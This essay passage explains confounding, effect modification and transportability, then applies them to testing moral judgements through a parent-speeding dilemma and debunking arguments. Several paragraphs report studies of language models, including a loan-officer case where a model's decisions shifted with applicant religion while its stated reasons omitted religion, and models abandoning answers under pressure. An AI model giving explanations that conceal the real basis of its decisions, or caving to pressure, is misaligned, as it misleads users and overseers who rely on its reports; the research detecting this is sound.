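When a judgement changes with the context, a fact in the new context may have changed how much a consideration matters, or the consideration may never have mattered and may only have accompanied something that did. Medical researchers have to distinguish the same two possibilities when a drug is associated with recovery in one group of patients but not in another.

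They call the misleading kind of link *confounding*. Suppose a hospital gives a drug mostly to young patients, and 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones recover whether they take it or not. If three-quarters of the patients who take the drug are young, compared with a quarter of those who don't, 70% of the takers recover and 50% of the others. The drug seems to add 20 percentage points, but it does nothing, and the gap disappears when we compare patients of the same age. On the definition in *Exchangeability of Measures of Association Before and After Exposure Status Is Flipped*, there is no confounding if the takers recover as often as everyone would have if everyone had taken the drug, and the others as often as everyone would have without it. (A drug that works can be confounded too, and a simple comparison then gives the wrong size for its effect.)

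In *effect modification*, the drug does work, but how well it works depends on a third factor. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, defines this by asking what would happen to the same people with and without the drug. Let Y₁ be a patient's outcome with the drug and Y₀ the outcome without it. A factor Z is an effect modifier if the drug does not itself change Z, and if the average effect among people with the same value of Z,

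E[Y₁ − Y₀ | Z = z],

is larger for some values of z than for others. If a drug adds 20 points for young patients and 5 for old ones, separating the ages reveals a difference instead of removing one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* therefore advises researchers to report a modified effect for every group, because an average would hide it. In the example of pleasure and cruelty, laughter was confounded, while cruelty modified the effect of pleasure.

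VanderWeele points out that an effect can vary on one scale and stay constant on another. Suppose one fact raises a model's willingness to break a rule from 5% to 15% in one context and from 45% to 55% in another. Both rises are 10 points, but the first triples the willingness and the second increases it by about a fifth. A claim that context changed a consideration's weight therefore needs to specify whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. The exception is a reversal, where a fact makes a verdict more likely in one context and less likely in another, because it shows up on both scales.

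An effect modifier also need not cause the difference in effect. In one of VanderWeele's examples, genes affect how a drug changes blood pressure, and hair colour is correlated with those genes. The drug may then work better for people with one hair colour, but dyeing their hair would make no difference. Epidemiologists still count hair colour as an effect modifier, and *Four Types of Effect Modification*, by VanderWeele and Robins, classifies effect modifiers by the causal relations behind them. In the sense used so far, a modifier of a moral consideration has to change the consideration's force, not just be correlated with something that does.

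### Carrying an effect to a new population

If researchers know what modifies an effect and have measured it, they can predict the effect somewhere new. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this problem *transportability*. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, then

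effect in New York = Σ_z (effect in Los Angeles at age z) × (share of New Yorkers aged z).

Suppose the treatment adds 20 points for people under 60 and 5 points for older people. If 80% of people in Los Angeles are under 60, the average effect there is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points. If only half of New Yorkers are under 60, the average effect there is 12.5 points. The averages differ even though the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities.

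The observer in the example of pleasure and cruelty could have used this formula if she had recorded both facts. She could have predicted that pleasure's average effect would reverse in the second town, using only its effect on each kind of act in the first town and the share of cruel acts in the second. The reversal would then have confirmed her account of pleasure instead of making pleasure look spurious.

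The formula can fail if the measured factor is a proxy. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers record how well people speak the language instead of their age. Language skill doesn't change the treatment's effect, but it is correlated with age. If 60% of fluent speakers in Los Angeles are under 60, the treatment adds 14 points for fluent speakers there. If only 30% of fluent speakers in New York are under 60, it adds 9.5 points for them. Reweighting by language skill would assume these two effects were equal. If the cities had the same mix of ages and differed only because New Yorkers learned the language younger, the researchers should use the Los Angeles average unchanged.

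We can't tell from records of treatment, skill and recovery which of these stories is true, because both fit the records. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that when researchers assume something stays constant, they have to justify the assumption with knowledge about causes, such as how the body handles a drug as it ages. Similarly, we need some idea of why a fact would change a moral judgement before we can expect it to do so elsewhere.

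### Can anyone name the modifier?

Suppose Nora's son has broken his arm and she is driving him to hospital. She thinks his pain justifies driving at 40 miles an hour where the limit is 30. But she thinks she would have to keep to the limit for a stranger's son with the same injury. Her view is not unusual, since both people and language models became more willing to break rules when strangers were replaced with relatives.

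When we ask Nora what makes the difference, she says that he is her son, which gives us something to check. If she had no answer, her two verdicts might reflect only her mood or the order of our questions. But she might also be responding to a relevant fact that she can't put into words, as speakers do with grammar.

The greater danger is that people find answers too easily. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position, and the reasons they gave cited differences that didn't exist. Joshua Greene, who also ran the experiments on personal force, takes many such results to show that people make up sensible justifications without noticing. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually make moral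 judgments by emotional intuition and find reasons afterwards.

People even justify choices they didn't make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people pick the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and they failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One participant rejected an answer that described Lucifer as a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate". Some explanations were vague and others still fitted the original choice, so not everyone invented reasons. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. So people notice more swaps when they care about the question. Nora cares about her son, but her explanation could still be wrong.

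Language models have the same weakness. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices that fitted much cruder reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a loan officer, received two versions of an application that differed by one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one version, saying the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other, saying his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts, without mentioning religion in either explanation.

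### Does changing only the modifier change the judgement?

To test whether religion affected the model's decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2,500 applications. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed between the two versions of an application, religion appeared among the model's stated reasons only 12.4% of the time.

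The comparison also separates an effect from noise. Suppose the model approved 150 applicants only in the version with the minority religion and 58 only in the other version. (These numbers are invented to match the reported effect.) Random variation would produce changes in both directions about equally often. The 92 extra approvals in the version with the minority religion, or 3.7% of 2,500, are good evidence that the sentence about religion made a difference.

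This test can expose an invented reason as well as a hidden one. If a model says it would have approved the loan if the debts had been smaller, we can make them smaller and ask again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this approach with ten models on simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative. We could also show that Nora's explanation was false if we asked her separately about a stranger and she gave the same verdict.

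Comparing cases that already differ is less reliable than changing a case and observing the result. Suppose exercise makes a diet drug work better in children. VanderWeele describes how sugar could hide this, if the children who eat the most of it both gain more weight and become more active. The drug might then appear to work equally well in active and inactive children. An experimenter who set how much the children exercised would find the difference.

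But it is hard to change only one detail. Arcuschin and colleagues used one language model to write the altered versions and another to reject those that changed too much, yet some odd combinations remained, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia. Replacing Nora's son with a stranger's son changes more than the relationship, because a mother knows how her own son normally reacts to pain, and a reader may assume that the other boy's parents are on their way.

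### Does changing everything else leave it alone?

We can test such assumptions by stating the facts they concern. Suppose a model tells Nora she may speed in 80% of its answers about her son and 40% of its answers about the stranger. We then add to both versions that nobody else can drive the boy. If the figures become 80% and 78%, the original gap came from an assumption that somebody else would help the stranger, not from the relationship. If they become 80% and 45%, this assumption explains little of the gap.

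The same method can test other possible proxies. We can make Nora equally sure how badly each boy is hurt, put both in the seat beside her, give them the same name and age, and change the order of the questions. These changes may make the advice about both boys stricter or more lenient, but the test is whether the difference between them remains and is larger than the variation in the model's answers to identical prompts.

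However, some of the other facts ought to matter. If the road passes a school as the children are leaving, Nora should slow down for either boy, and the gap in the model's advice should shrink or disappear. A tester who treated the school as irrelevant would wrongly count this change as instability. As with Nozick's admissible transformations, the tester has to decide which changes to allow.

It is also impossible to change everything, so a proxy that nobody has thought of can survive. An influence that survives these changes can still be a bad one. For example, a landlord's prejudice against immigrants may stay the same whatever their names, their jobs or the weather on the day they apply.

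### Does the modifier predict new judgements?

An explanation that fits two verdicts may have been devised to fit them. We can test it better by using it to predict judgements we haven't yet seen. Suppose the model is 35 points more lenient towards parents when breaking the rule endangers nobody, but only 5 points more lenient when it puts other people at risk. Our first set of dilemmas is 80% harmless and 20% risky, so the average gap is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 5 = 29 points. For a new set that is 30% harmless and 70% risky, the transport formula predicts a gap of 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 5 = 14 points. If we find 14, the change from 29 needs no further explanation, but if we find 30, we have probably missed something.

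A proxy can pass this test as long as it keeps occurring with the real modifier, so the new cases should separate the two. For Nora, "my son" could stand for a genetic relationship, years of living together or her responsibility for him. We could ask her about an adopted daughter, a biological son she gave up at birth, and a neighbour's boy in her care for the weekend. If she would speed for the adopted daughter and the neighbour's boy but not for the son she gave up, responsibility predicts her judgements better than genes do.

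We should also ask about other parents. Suppose the stranger has a car and can take only one of the two injured boys, his son or Nora's. If Nora thinks parents may favour their own children, she should accept that he may take his son and leave hers to wait. If she thinks he must treat the boys equally while she needn't, the modifier was closer to "it benefits me". The original pair of cases could not have revealed this, because both explanations led to the same verdicts there.

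Successful prediction still isn't approval. If we knew the landlord's prejudice, we could predict his decisions very well.

### Does the judge endorse the difference?

People who judge two cases differently sometimes stop doing so when somebody points out the difference. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this *moral consistency reasoning*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* mentions their account as an optimistic response to evidence that arbitrary changes, such as reordering cases, affect moral thinking.

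Paulo retells their main example in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (2019). During the Second World War, Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door. The mother reluctantly decided to surrender him, because the Nazis would kill her family if they found out it was hiding him. Her son Marius then asked what a family in Oslo should do if he were the one on the run. The thought of anyone surrendering Marius revolted her. She could see no morally relevant difference between him and Jan, so she decided to help Jan escape.

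Her two responses were what Campbell and Kumar call *practically inconsistent*. Two responses to similar cases are inconsistent in this sense if they would lead to incompatible actions had the cases been one and the same. Paulo describes how people deal with this:

1. They respond quickly and intuitively to each case.
2. They notice that the cases seem alike, and look for a difference that would explain their responses.
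3. If the difference they find doesn't seem to matter, they feel uncomfortable about the inconsistency.
4. They either revise the response they are less sure of or suggest another difference.
5. If they suggest another difference, they test it on new cases and start again.

Peter Singer's argument about the drowning child works the same way. Someone who would rescue the child but not give money to a starving one may first point to distance. If distance doesn't seem to matter, they may say that many other people could help the starving child. Singer therefore imagines idle bystanders around the pond, and most people still think they should wade in themselves.

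*Fallible but improvable* (2026) tested whether people revise their judgements like this. In its main experiment, 1,313 people used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. They rated the two cases in a pair differently 62% of the time. Each person then judged the cases again under one of three arrangements.

| Second round | Inconsistent pairs that became closer | Inconsistent pairs that became equal | Average fall in a person's inconsistency score |
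|---|---|---|---|
| Cases shown separately | 56% | 38% | 23% |
| Cases shown together | 68% | 52% | 38% |
| Cases shown together, after a question about consistency | 66% | 51% | 48% |

People became more consistent even when they saw the cases separately, and seeing them together helped further. Asking people directly whether their first answers were consistent had no clear further effect. Some people admitted to an inconsistency but kept it, while others removed one they had never acknowledged. The experiment is good evidence that many differences between a person's answers disappear when the person reconsiders them. But people who kept a difference may have disagreed with the researchers that the cases were equivalent.

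Marius's mother needed her son to raise the question, which may be typical. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 814 and 1,623 people in Britain, in which they did. People spent longer checking other people's judgements, but this explained only a small part of the difference. So if Nora sees nothing wrong with her two verdicts, we should also ask somebody else to look at them.

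Asking people for their reasons can also change their judgement. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports an experiment in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, but not to consequences. If we ask Nora for her reasons, she might become stricter about speeding in both cases. The gap between her two judgements would then close even though she hadn't decided that her son is no different from a stranger's.

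Endorsement is even weaker evidence for language models, at least those that researchers have tested this way. When Wu told 15 models, all since superseded, that they had chosen an answer they had rejected, nine almost always objected. But when Wu described a model's choice correctly and pressed it to change its answer, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. Models can also stick to an answer for bad reasons. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model tended to keep an earlier answer that it could see was its own. When researchers told it that a different model had given the answer, seeing that answer made no significant difference. Whether a model stands by its advice to Nora may therefore depend more on how she asks, and on whose advice it thinks it is defending, than on anything about her son.

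### Debunking a difference

A *debunking argument* undermines someone's grounds for a belief without trying to show that the belief is false. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, recommend aiming such arguments at pairs of judgements:

1. Some difference D is the main reason why a person judges two similar cases differently.
2. D is morally irrelevant.
3. So the person is unjustified in holding one or both of the judgements.

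Experiments can support the first premise, but the second is a moral claim. Kumar and May cite a study in which judges granted parole to about 65% of applicants after a meal and almost none just before one, though they add that a single study is not strong enough support. If hunger explains the difference, the judges had no good reason to treat similar prisoners differently. The argument shows only that something has to change. Some commentators concluded that hungry judges are too harsh, but judges who have just eaten may equally be too lenient.

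Kumar and Campbell (2012), in *On the Normative Significance of Experimental Moral Psychology*, conclude that if people distinguish trolley cases because of an irrelevant factor such as personal force, this undermines attempts to justify treating the cases differently. It doesn't follow that pushing the man off the bridge is permissible, since someone could restore consistency by judging it wrong to pull the lever too.

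A factor can also look irrelevant because of how we describe it. Kumar and May imagine someone who supports affirmative action for black people but not for white people. It may be more accurate to say that this person is responding to a history of mistreatment, which plausibly matters, than to skin colour, which doesn't. In Nora's case, "he carries half my genes" sounds like a poor reason to break a speed limit, and "he depends on me" sounds like a better one. The cases of the adopted daughter and the neighbour's boy matter partly because Nora's answers about them help us choose the right description.

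Someone might instead try to debunk all favouritism towards children at once. Parents who cared for their own offspring left more descendants, so natural selection could explain why people believe in special duties to family whether or not such duties exist. Kumar and May list duties to kin among the moral beliefs with a plausible evolutionary explanation, but they think that arguments this broad face a dilemma. A cause that is clearly a bad guide to morality, such as the wording of a question, explains too little of the belief, while a cause that explains a lot of it isn't clearly a bad guide. Evolution is a cause of the second kind. If parents do have special duties to their children, a process that made them devoted would have led them towards the truth. To show that it misled them, the debunker would first have to show that there are no such duties.

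### Should it matter that he is her son?

Suppose Nora's judgement passes every test. She says the relationship makes the difference, and changing the relationship changes her verdict. The gap remains when the boys' injuries, names and chances of other help are the same. Her responsibility for a child correctly predicts what she says about new cases, including cases where other parents favour their own children over hers. She has talked it over with a friend and hasn't changed her mind. The gap would then be very unlikely to be noise, and we would have ruled out every proxy we had thought to test.

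A philosopher who believes in *impartiality* could accept all this and still think Nora is wrong. On this view, everyone's interests count equally, and the stranger's son is in just as much pain as hers. The tests have shown that Nora responds to a relationship, but the impartialist denies that a relationship changes how much a child's pain matters. A defender of *partiality* thinks that being a boy's mother gives Nora reasons that she doesn't have towards other boys. The two philosophers therefore disagree about the second premise of the debunking argument, which in Nora's case is that being her son is morally irrelevant.

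An impartialist can approve of a great deal of favouritism. Parents usually know their own children best, and children generally do better when particular adults are devoted to them. Children would probably be worse off if everyone divided their attention equally among them all. Impartialists and their opponents therefore often agree that a mother should put her own child to bed rather than somebody else's. To tell the two views apart, we need a case in which favouring one's own child does no more good than helping another.

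Nora's choice becomes such a case if we stipulate that speeding would help both boys equally and put pedestrians at the same small risk. An impartialist would say she should speed for both or for neither, but a defender of partiality could say the risk is worth taking only for her son.

Portmore, in *Consequentialism and Moral Rationalism*, objects that utilitarianism asks too much of people, because it requires them to sacrifice their own projects and interests whenever this would increase total welfare. This familiar argument for partiality may explain why Nora needn't give up her whole evening for a stranger's son, but it doesn't obviously explain why she may put pedestrians at risk for her own. The pedestrians have projects and interests too, and they are in just as much danger when the passenger is her son. A defender of partiality needs a further argument that parents may sometimes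 impose burdens on other people, and not just decline to bear burdens themselves.

Moral consistency reasoning can't supply the missing premise because, as Paulo points out, it depends on a prior understanding of which features make two cases relevantly similar. Jan's case could fall under the maxim "help those who are in danger", which would make it wrong to surrender him, or under "protect your family", which might make it right.

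Marius's question also changed two things at once. It put him in Jan's place, and it put another family in danger instead of his own. His mother might have replied that she would beg the family in Oslo to hide him, but that they would be entitled to protect their own children first, as she was. She would then have treated like cases alike and still handed Jan over. An impartialist would think she was terribly mistaken about what matters, but not that she was inconsistent.
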